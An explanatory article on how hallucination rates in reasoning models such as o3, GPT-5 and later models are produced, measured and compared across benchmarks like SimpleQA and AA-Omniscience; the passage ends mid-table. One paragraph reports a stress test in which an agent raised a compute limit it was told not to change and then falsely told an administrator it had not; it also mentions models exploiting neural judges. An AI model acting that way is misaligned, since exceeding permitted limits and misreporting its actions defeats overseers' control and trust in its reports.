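# Hallucination rates in reasoning models and what web search does to them

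## How a reasoning model answers a factual question

In the safety document released with its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1 (OpenAI, 2025). The company observed that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

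A hallucination is a plausible statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the cited evidence. Developers train reasoning models such as o1, o3 and o4-mini, largely through reinforcement learning, to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A reasoning model can answer a factual question using information stored in its weights during training. It can also search the web and base its answer on the pages it retrieves, which is called search grounding.

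### Pretraining and parametric knowledge

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. As OpenAI explains in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns which continuations are likely. That is enough for spelling and grammar, because the same patterns recur throughout the text, but no pattern lets the model predict a stranger's birthday.

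Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this observation into a lower bound. Any language model can double as a classifier that accepts a statement when the model gives it a high enough probability. Suppose someone tests that classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and call its misclassification rate err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model itself generates errors then satisfies

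err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| count the valid and erroneous statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from those of its training text. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. Where the classifier has no pattern to learn, the model must therefore err often, even if its training text contained no falsehoods. In a simplified setting the bound becomes concrete: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear over and over, and models rarely miss them. The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining. Later training can bring errors down, partly by teaching abstention, which means declining to give a specific answer.

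A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights. A model can store a fact without being able to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer all four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the original sentence. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall 25–33%. Obscurity hurt recall far more than storage. The storage figure probably overstates how much the models store in general, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text. A fact that only a local newspaper printed may well not be stored at all.

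### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A reasoning model then gets further training on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI has only outlined its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published its own. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model puts its final answer to a math problem in a box, where a simple rule compares it with the known solution. A compiler checks the answers to programming problems. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as a judge on these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

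In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) required DeepSeek-R1-Zero to write its reasoning before its answer, but did not constrain what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, and it began to check earlier steps and try other approaches.

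An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) write that training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected value of r(ŷ, y), where ŷ is the model's answer and y is the reference answer. The chain of thought comes before ŷ but is not an input to r.

One method of training reasoning models samples a group of attempts at the same question, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and anything else 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. The program then makes every word of the right attempts more likely, including the reasoning, and every word of the wrong ones less likely. An attempt that reaches the right answer through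 a false statement scores the same as one with sound reasoning. "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, which is one reason to suspect that this training favours guessing.

### Why facts differ from mathematics

A reasoning model can use extra steps to derive the answer to a competition problem and catch slips along the way, because the problem contains everything needed to determine its answer. A question about a date gives the model almost nothing to derive the answer from. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, model such questions as "arbitrary facts", whose answers nobody could infer from the wording. They argue that a longer chain of thought cannot add information about the true answer, because it only reprocesses what a fixed model already holds. In their tests of 14 reasoning models without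 search, more computation did not consistently raise accuracy.

Reasoning can still improve recall considerably below that ceiling, because models store more facts than they readily recall. Calderon and colleagues found that a chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but could not produce directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can run with or without a chain of thought. The model answered 20.6% of 1,000 short factual questions correctly without a chain of thought, and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Some of the benefit evidently comes from extra computation, whatever the words. Recalling related facts also helps. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without a chain of thought, but it succeeded after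 listing the kings before him.

The model generates those related facts itself, and some are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked each one with a search-equipped model. On the same question set, chains whose checked facts were all true led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains written for the same question and still found a gap.

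It is less clear whether practice at mathematics teaches a model to recall facts well. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero left it weak at open-domain question answering. Ma and Hewitt found that adding the instruction "think step-by-step" to prompts for four reasoning models improved factual recall by 0.8 percentage points on average, while three of the four did slightly worse at mathematics. They take this as a sign that the models already reason nearly as well as they can about mathematics, but not about facts. The effect is small, however, and the strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, improved on both.

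Their training experiment is better evidence. Training the open model GPT-OSS-20B with outcome rewards on trivia questions raised its score on a trivia test from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, a set of harder and more obscure questions, the same training raised its score only from 3.5% to 4.1%. Practice at recall seems to help when the answer is already in the model's weights, and a model of that size probably lacks most of the facts SimpleQA tests.

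### One question, answered from memory

Suppose a model is asked what year Harlan Voss became clerk of Dunmore County. In this invented example, Voss became deputy clerk in 1983, won the election for clerk in November 1986 and took office in January 1987. Real test sets contain similar questions, such as one in SimpleQA that asks for the years in which Santa Anna was vice president.

If the training text mentioned Voss's first day in office once or never, the model may have nothing to retrieve. Its chain of thought then lists related claims, such as that clerks in that state serve four-year terms, that elections fall in even years, and that Voss held the post in the 1990s. If all of this is right, it narrows the answer to a few candidates, say 1983, 1987 and 1991, but gives no reason to pick one. The model may then invent a detail, for instance that Voss's predecessor retired in 1982, which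 makes 1983 look well supported.

Zhao and colleagues recorded a case of this in GPT-OSS-20B, on a question about when an AI society had recognised a certain researcher. At low reasoning effort, the model abstained. At high effort, it made up supporting details as its reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and its answer was wrong. This was typical of the model on SimpleQA, where 95% of its new errors at higher effort came from questions it had left unanswered at lower effort.

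Finally, the model either gives a year or abstains. "1987" is correct and "1983" is an error, but both count as attempted answers. "I don't know" is an abstention, and it would be the better response here unless the model's weights encode the date.

### The same question, answered with search

Web pages can supply information that a model can't produce by reasoning for longer. With search, the model has to find and read a date instead of recalling it, so it makes different kinds of errors. OpenAI's developer documentation for its web search tool, current in late 2026, describes most of the stages of this process. Other companies' products differ in detail.

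In the standard set-up, the model chooses whether to search. If it doesn't, it answers the Voss question from memory, with all the risks above. If it does, it writes a query. "Harlan Voss clerk" may bring up a namesake in another county, and "Harlan Voss 1983" includes the model's earlier guess, which favours pages that seem to confirm it.

The tool then returns a limited amount of text from the results. Developers can adjust the limit, restrict the search to certain websites, or confine it to stored copies of pages, which may be out of date. The results may not include the page with the right date. If the tool fails, the model should report the failure, but it may instead carry on as if it had found something.

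Suppose the search returns three pages: a list of past clerks on the county's website, a newspaper report from November 1986, and a family-history site that wrongly gives 1983 as the year Voss became clerk. A reasoning model can open any of these and look for a phrase within it. If it relies on the family-history site, it will give a wrong answer even if it reads the page correctly. The newspaper report is reliable, but a model that opens it may mistake the date of the election for the date Voss took office and answer 1986.

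The model composes the answer in a separate step, drawing on both the retrieved text and its parametric knowledge. It can repeat a guess from early in the chain of thought in its final answer, even after a page has contradicted it. It may also combine details from different pages, such as the newspaper's year and the county website's wording.

The citations come last. By default, the answer includes links in the text, each with a data record that gives the page's address and title and the place in the answer where the link applies. The record doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence. For example, the model could correctly write "1987" but link to the county's list of clerks, which might name Voss without giving a date. According to the documentation, the model also often consults more pages than it cites, so a reader who checks only the links may never see the page that caused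 an error.

### Three things called hallucination

"Voss took office in 1983" is a false statement about the world. OpenAI used "hallucination" in this sense for o3, and checking for it requires only a reliable reference answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a paper on training small reasoning models, calls this factual hallucination and distinguishes it from faithfulness hallucination, in which the output departs from its source.

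Giving the correct year with a link to the undated list of clerks is a case of the latter, because the cited source does not support the statement. An answer can also be false but supported by its source, as when it gives "1983" and cites the family-history site. A grader who only compares answers with a reference will pass the unsupported 1987 and fail the supported 1983. Checking only whether the links support the claims gives the opposite results.

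People also use "hallucination" when a model gives a false account of what it did, such as saying it had checked the county's records when it had run no search. The o3 safety document describes a related case from the evaluator Apollo Research, in a test that pushed the model hard towards a goal. An agent with a limit of 100 computing credits, and instructions not to change the limit, raised it to 500. When an administrator later asked about this, the agent falsely replied that it had stayed within the original limit. OpenAI classes this as deception, and because the test was built to provoke deception, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary answers misreport a search.

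A log of the model's tool calls can show whether it ran a search. Gekhman and colleagues often found plans to search in chains of thought even though they had switched search off. Such a plan is weaker evidence of a false report than a claim to have searched, because a model that plans a search has not claimed to have run one. It is harder to check whether a chain of thought matches the computation that produced the answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such mismatches as a separate problem, unfaithfulness, and reserves "hallucination" for plausible but incorrect content.

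## How hallucination rates are calculated

Researchers calculate hallucination rates in several ways, even when they agree on what a hallucination is. For short factual questions, they usually divide the number of wrong answers by some total. The same set of answers can give a rate of 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on which total they use.

### One set of answers, five figures

When a question has a single right answer, a human or model grader can mark each response as right, wrong or an abstention. R is the number of right responses, W the number of wrong responses, A the number of abstentions and N the total number of questions.

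In September 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small reasoning models, tested without web search. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%.

| Figure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | R / N | 24% | 22% |
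| Error rate over all questions | W / N | 75% | 26% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | W / (R + W) | 76% | 54% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | W / (W + A) | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | 100 × (R − W) / N | −51 | −4 |

OpenAI treats the error rate over all questions as the hallucination rate. This is how often a user can expect a wrong answer to questions like those in the test. The older model's rate was almost three times the newer model's, although the older model was slightly more accurate.

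Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate over attempted answers. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini's improvement over o4-mini was much smaller, because more than half of its answers were wrong. If o4-mini had skipped half the questions at random, about 76% of its remaining answers would still have been wrong, so the newer model evidently tended to skip questions it was more likely to get wrong.

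Error rates over all questions and over only the questions a model answers can rank models in opposite orders. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, reports that Anthropic's small model Claude 3 Haiku gave wrong answers to 20% of all questions, compared with 61% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Haiku abstained on three quarters of the questions. When it answered, it was wrong about four times in five, while GPT-4o was wrong about three times in five.

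The error rate over non-correct responses measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, calls this the hallucination rate. It is useful for studying how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge, but it is easy to misread because the denominator shrinks as accuracy rises. For example, a model that gets 30 of 100 questions right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 35, would have a rate of 50%. A better-informed model that gets 80 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 5, would have a rate of 75%, even though it makes fewer than half as many errors.

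Multiplying this rate by one minus the accuracy gives the error rate over all questions. For instance, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39% in the original AA-Omniscience results, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. The two published figures add up to 120% because they are shares of different sets of questions.

In a September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. This means only that when the model didn't answer correctly, it almost always abstained or gave a partial answer, which it could have done while knowing very little.

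The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Both models in the table scored below 0, which is the score for abstaining on every question. For other users, Wei and colleagues suggest choosing a penalty p, scoring each right answer 1, each wrong answer −p and each abstention 0, and averaging over all questions. The average is positive only if more than p / (1 + p) of attempted answers are right. This threshold is 50% for p = 1, which gives the net score, and 90% for p = 9, which none of the models they tested reached.

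### Tests with short answers

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. A paid trainer wrote each question and its reference answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if a second trainer independently gave the same answer. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. The first trainer also checked responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use the question only if at least one response was wrong.

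To rank models by a single number, Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right:

F = 2R / (2R + 2W + A)

A model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it is more than 50% sure of an answer, but much less certain guesses can help too. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is greater than F/2, where F is the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

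*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities alone. The researchers removed near-duplicates, questions with irreconcilable sources, and questions whose source websites restricted AI companies' use of their pages. They also balanced the topics and kept the harder questions where they had a choice.

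The results for the two small OpenAI models support the contrast in the table. o4-mini answered about 74% of the cleaned questions incorrectly, and GPT-5 mini, the version of gpt-5-thinking-mini for developers, about 23%. Their F-scores were 23.4 and 24.6, which don't show the threefold difference in wrong answers.

The 33% hallucination rate for o3 came from a different test, PersonQA, which OpenAI keeps internal. OpenAI describes it only as a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people. The software developer Simon Willison noted that, as far as he could tell, the company had shared no further details. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how obscure the people are or whether the reference answers are right.

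OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If so, the shares of right and wrong answers would add up to 100%, but for o3 they are 59% and 33%. Most likely the denominator is all questions, and the remaining 8% are abstentions. OpenAI later reported its SimpleQA results this way, with an explicit abstention rate.

AA-Omniscience tests professional knowledge more than trivia. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were ambiguous or too easy. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 could favour models in the same family. The models have no search tool and are told that admitting they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer. The headline figure, the Omniscience Index,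 is the net score, so it runs from −100 to 100.

AA-Omniscience also has a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. Partial answers count in N and in the denominator of the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = W / (P + W + A)

where P is the number of partial answers. A grader who marks "25" as partial instead of wrong therefore lowers the rate. The instructions to the grading model are not entirely consistent on this point. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28 million.

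### Long answers and their individual claims

A biography can be mostly right and still contain several errors, so researchers usually grade long answers one claim at a time. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and split the responses into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 on average. Human annotators then checked each fact against English Wikipedia. The score is

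f(y) = supported facts in response y / all facts in response y

FActScore = average of f(y) over the responses in which the model did not abstain

The difference between a FActScore and 100% includes more than false claims, so it is not a hallucination rate. Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with a language model, scored 71.5%. Over half of the missing 28.5 points came from facts that the annotators considered irrelevant to the request. The annotators also counted some facts as unsupported because the person's Wikipedia page did not mention them, which is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction.

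FActScore also doesn't measure what a response leaves out. A model can score better by writing less, particularly if it stops early, because all three systems made more errors later in their biographies. Min and colleagues suggest that well-known facts such as nationality tend to come first, and that early errors lead to later ones.

LongFact is a similar test that covers more subjects. A language model wrote its questions, which ask for detailed responses about specific things, such as people and places, or about broad concepts. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took prompts from both LongFact and FActScore but checked the responses against the web instead of Wikipedia alone. It reported the share of claims with errors, so its results on FActScore prompts are not FActScores in the original sense.

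A claim-level rate is the share of individual claims that are false, while a response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one false claim. They differ little for one-line answers, but the gap grows quickly with length. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that a response with n claims contains at least one error is then

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

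which is 2% for one claim, 18% for ten and 51% for 35. A reader who needs every detail of a biography to be right could be let down half the time by a model with a claim-level rate of only 2%.

In practice, errors are not independent. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure, so a disproportionate number of the errors were in biographies of obscure people. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) also found that right and wrong answers tend to come in runs within a long response. Such clustering lowers the response-level rate. In the extreme case, if all the errors fell in 2% of the responses, the response-level rate would be only 2%.

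Islam and colleagues asked 16 models the same factual questions, both on their own and as part of longer requests, and found that the answers differed systematically. A model may give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it directly but get it wrong in an account of his life. SimpleQA results are therefore a poor guide to how many errors a model will make in a long report.

Hallucination rates also depend on how severe an error must be to count. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking had a claim-level rate 65% lower than o3's, counting both minor and major errors, and 78% fewer responses with at least one major error. The two reductions differ partly because the second excludes minor errors and partly because it counts responses instead of claims.

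### How reliable the graders are

Short answers are the easiest to grade. For SimpleQA, a ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two.

In another, less reassuring check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Fifteen of those 56 turned out to be right. Fifteen grading mistakes in 1,000 would barely change the measured error rate of a model that gets three quarters of the questions wrong, but they made up more than a quarter of the trainer's apparent errors. As models improve, grading mistakes can account for a growing share of their measured error rates.

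Small changes to a grader's instructions can also move responses from one category to another. Under the original SimpleQA instructions, a response that lists several possible answers without choosing one counts as wrong. Haas and colleagues count it as an abstention, which lowers all three of a model's error rates if its other responses include both right and wrong answers. They also accept a range of values for many numerical questions. The original grader had rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

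Most real conversations have no reference answer, so the grader has to find its own evidence. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to identify major and minor factual errors in responses to the ChatGPT-style prompts. OpenAI has published the full procedure for the LongFact and FActScore prompts. In that procedure, o3 first lists the relevant factual claims in a response. Separate copies of o3 then receive these claims in groups of ten, search the web up to three times per claim, and mark each claim true, false or unsure.

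To validate the grader used on the ChatGPT-style prompts, OpenAI asked people to judge the claims the grader had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that the human checkers had missed. The company took this as a reason to trust the grader.

That reading is plausible, since a model that searches for every claim may well be more thorough than a person. But the check could not reveal false claims that the grader had failed to extract, and inspecting only the disagreements could not reveal claims that both the grader and the human got wrong. The 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. If a grader and a human each marked a random 90% of claims as true, they would agree 82% of the time.

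A disagreement rate of 25% is also large compared with the error rates the grader is meant to measure, so its absolute figures are uncertain. Comparisons between models are more reliable, provided that the grader's mistakes affect the models about equally. In the LongFact and FActScore tests, o3 graded its own claims as well as those of the GPT-5 models. If o3 graded its own claims more leniently, that would have lowered its own measured error rate, so it cannot explain the GPT-5 models' lower rates.

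Human graders also make mistakes. Min and colleagues had two annotators label the same biographies, and the annotators agreed on 88–96% of the facts, depending on which system had written the biography. The researchers later re-examined 30 facts from Perplexity that annotators had marked unsupported and found three of the labels wrong. Long responses are a particular concern when language models do the grading. OpenAI researchers cite evidence that these graders sometimes accept incorrect long answers, even in mathematics.

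### Why published figures are hard to compare

Web access makes the largest difference. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, but the best model without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55% right. A score with search mainly measures whether the model can find and read a page, and should not appear in the same ranking as a score from memory. When OpenAI ran its LongFact and FActScore tests with browsing off, it also told the grader not to penalise false statements about what information was available on the web, since the model could not check.

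Test designers also choose questions because models get them wrong, so o4-mini's 75% error rate on SimpleQA does not mean that it gets three quarters of everyday questions wrong. Selection can put particular models at a disadvantage too. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models then scored significantly lower on the cleaned set than on the original, while o4-mini scored higher. The selection method probably explains at least part of this.

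Changes to a test can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 56.5% to 58.4% when Haas and colleagues introduced acceptable ranges for numerical answers, then fell to 55.6% when they removed the easiest remaining questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which left out questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell. The new version has 3,000 questions, half the original number, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

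The model behind a name can change too. In April 2025 OpenAI reported error rates on SimpleQA of 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. In August it reported 46% and 75%. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so random variation is unlikely to explain drops of four or five points. OpenAI warns in both reports that it uses the latest versions of existing models for comparison, and that their results may differ slightly from those at launch. An updated model is one likely explanation, though a change in the grader or test settings could have the same effect.

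Finally, some reference answers are wrong or incomplete. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA questions were faulty, for example because reputable sources gave different dates or because the question didn't specify driving or flying distance. The share is likely higher among the questions that strong models fail, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. Haas and colleagues first selected difficult questions, then checked the remaining 1,218 for conflicting sources and removed 145, or about 12%.

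## The reported rise in o3 and o4-mini, and later models

In April 2025, OpenAI compared three of its reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, the internal PersonQA and the public SimpleQA. OpenAI reported the accuracy and hallucination rates below. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, assuming both are shares of all questions, as they appear to be.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstentions | Error rate over attempted answers |
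|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse than the others, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The o3 results were more puzzling, because o3 got more questions right than o1 on both tests but also got more wrong. OpenAI said o3 tends to make more claims overall, an effect that was minor on SimpleQA but more pronounced on PersonQA.

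All three are reasoning models, so the table cannot show whether models that reason hallucinate more than models that don't.

### Where o3's extra errors came from

On PersonQA, o1 abstained on 37% of the questions and o3 on only 8%. o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the questions o1 had attempted, it got about 41% of the newly attempted ones right, while o1 had been right on about 75% of the questions it attempted.

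o3 answered 33% of all questions wrongly, compared with 16% for o1. Of that 17-point rise, 7 points come from attempting more questions. o3 attempted 92% of them, and at o1's 25% error rate over attempted answers it would have been wrong on 23% of all questions. The other 10 points come from o3's higher error rate over attempted answers, which was 36%.

Those 10 points do not show that o3 knew less. A model that skips fewer questions attempts more of the ones it is least sure of, which raises its error rate over attempted answers even if its knowledge stays the same. Fewer abstentions explain much of the rise, but o3 may also have given wrong answers to some questions that o1 got right. The two effects cannot be separated using OpenAI's totals.

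Right answers rose by 12 points with o3 and wrong answers by 17, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On SimpleQA, the rises were 2 and 7 points, so the threshold is about 0.3.

OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini is incomplete. Limited knowledge can explain why a model gives few right answers, but not why it gives wrong ones instead of abstaining. According to OpenAI, its smallest GPT-5 reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, later answered only 11% of SimpleQA questions correctly without web access. Because it abstained on 58%, it answered 31% incorrectly, far fewer than o4-mini.

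### How the press reported the rise

The PersonQA result received wide coverage. Willison found the jump from 16% to 33% interesting, but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines about o3 and o4-mini hallucinating far more than earlier models.

His doubt was reasonable. The version of the safety document that he quoted gave results only for PersonQA, an unpublished test, so early readers had nothing else to go on. OpenAI's later version includes SimpleQA, on which o3's hallucination rate was 7 points higher than o1's, compared with 17 points higher on PersonQA. The rate did double on PersonQA, as the headlines said, but they applied that result to the models in general.

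### GPT-5 compared with o3

Four months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which included a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and a faster model for everyday questions, gpt-5-main. The company compared both with their predecessors on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. OpenAI published these figures:

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
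|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Little of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 came from making fewer claims. It made almost as many correct claims per response, but only about 0.3 wrong ones, compared with about 1.1 for o3.

The table also makes o3's errors look less alarming. In everyday use with browsing, o3 was about as error-prone as GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model that OpenAI offered alongside it. GPT-4o had almost the same share of wrong claims and a slightly lower share of responses with a major error.

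Without web access, the improvement was much smaller. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, while the version of o3 that OpenAI tested at the time got 54% right and 46% wrong. Most of the drop in wrong answers came from gpt-5-thinking abstaining on 5% of the questions, whereas o3 attempted essentially all of them. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 44% right and 52% wrong, so on this test, too, the reasoning models did not make more errors.

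SimpleQA's questions are also harder than most questions in everyday conversations, so the gap between the two results does not measure how much browsing helps.

### GPT-5.5 and its 86% hallucination rate

In April 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience at its highest reasoning setting, which looked much worse than o3's 33%. On the same benchmark, the rate was 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy of any model tested so far, at 57%.

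This rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. The model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on about 6%.

The original GPT-5 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.5, at 81%, but answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to guess on, but it guessed on a slightly larger share of those.

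News coverage made this easy to miss. The technology site The Decoder reported both the accuracy and the hallucination rate in *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, but a reader who remembers only the 86% could easily take it for the share of answers that are wrong. The site's earlier article *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* described the rate as "the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts". Taken literally, that would be 100% for every model, because the definition leaves out abstentions.

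Artificial Analysis attributed most of GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 to knowledge, with only a modest improvement in the hallucination rate. The next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a hallucination rate of 92% at its maximum setting. No model had exceeded 67.2% accuracy on the test at that point, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have answered at least 30% of all questions wrongly.

The hallucination rate then fell. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and accuracy 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra missed fewer questions and gave wrong answers to a smaller share of those it missed, its error rate over all questions must have been about half of Sol's.

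### Errors that ChatGPT users reported

OpenAI has also tested its 2026 models on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributed the difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

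Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten claims per response, each with an independent 10% chance of being false. About 65% of its responses will contain an error. If a newer model lowers the chance of error per claim by 23%, to 7.7%, and still makes ten claims, about 55% of its responses will contain an error. If it makes twelve claims, about 62% will. The reader then finds errors in almost as many responses as before, but also gets more correct information.

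For the next model, OpenAI also measured whether the model repeated the error the user had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI separately had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used a model to label the results. From these labels, OpenAI forecast a 10% fall in cases where the model concealed its uncertainty.

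That improvement coincided with a rise from 86% to 92% on AA-Omniscience. The results are compatible because AA-Omniscience measures only what a model does when it fails to recall an obscure fact, while ChatGPT conversations also include many other kinds of error. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings on AA-Omniscience, which may explain some of the rise.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in the flagged conversations and was significantly less likely to repeat the errors that users had reported. The gains were largest when the model had little time to reason.

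OpenAI warns that error rates in these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that tend to produce hallucinations. The choice may also favour newer models, since older models are known to have failed in these conversations. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably misses the more plausible ones.

### Claude, Gemini and Grok

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the rankings of OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, mainly to higher accuracy.

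The table below shows how later models divided their answers. Asterisks mark figures calculated from the published ones. For example, a model with a net score of 33 and a hallucination rate of 50% must have got about 55% of the questions right and 22% wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Error rate over non-correct responses | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39%* | 88% | 17* |
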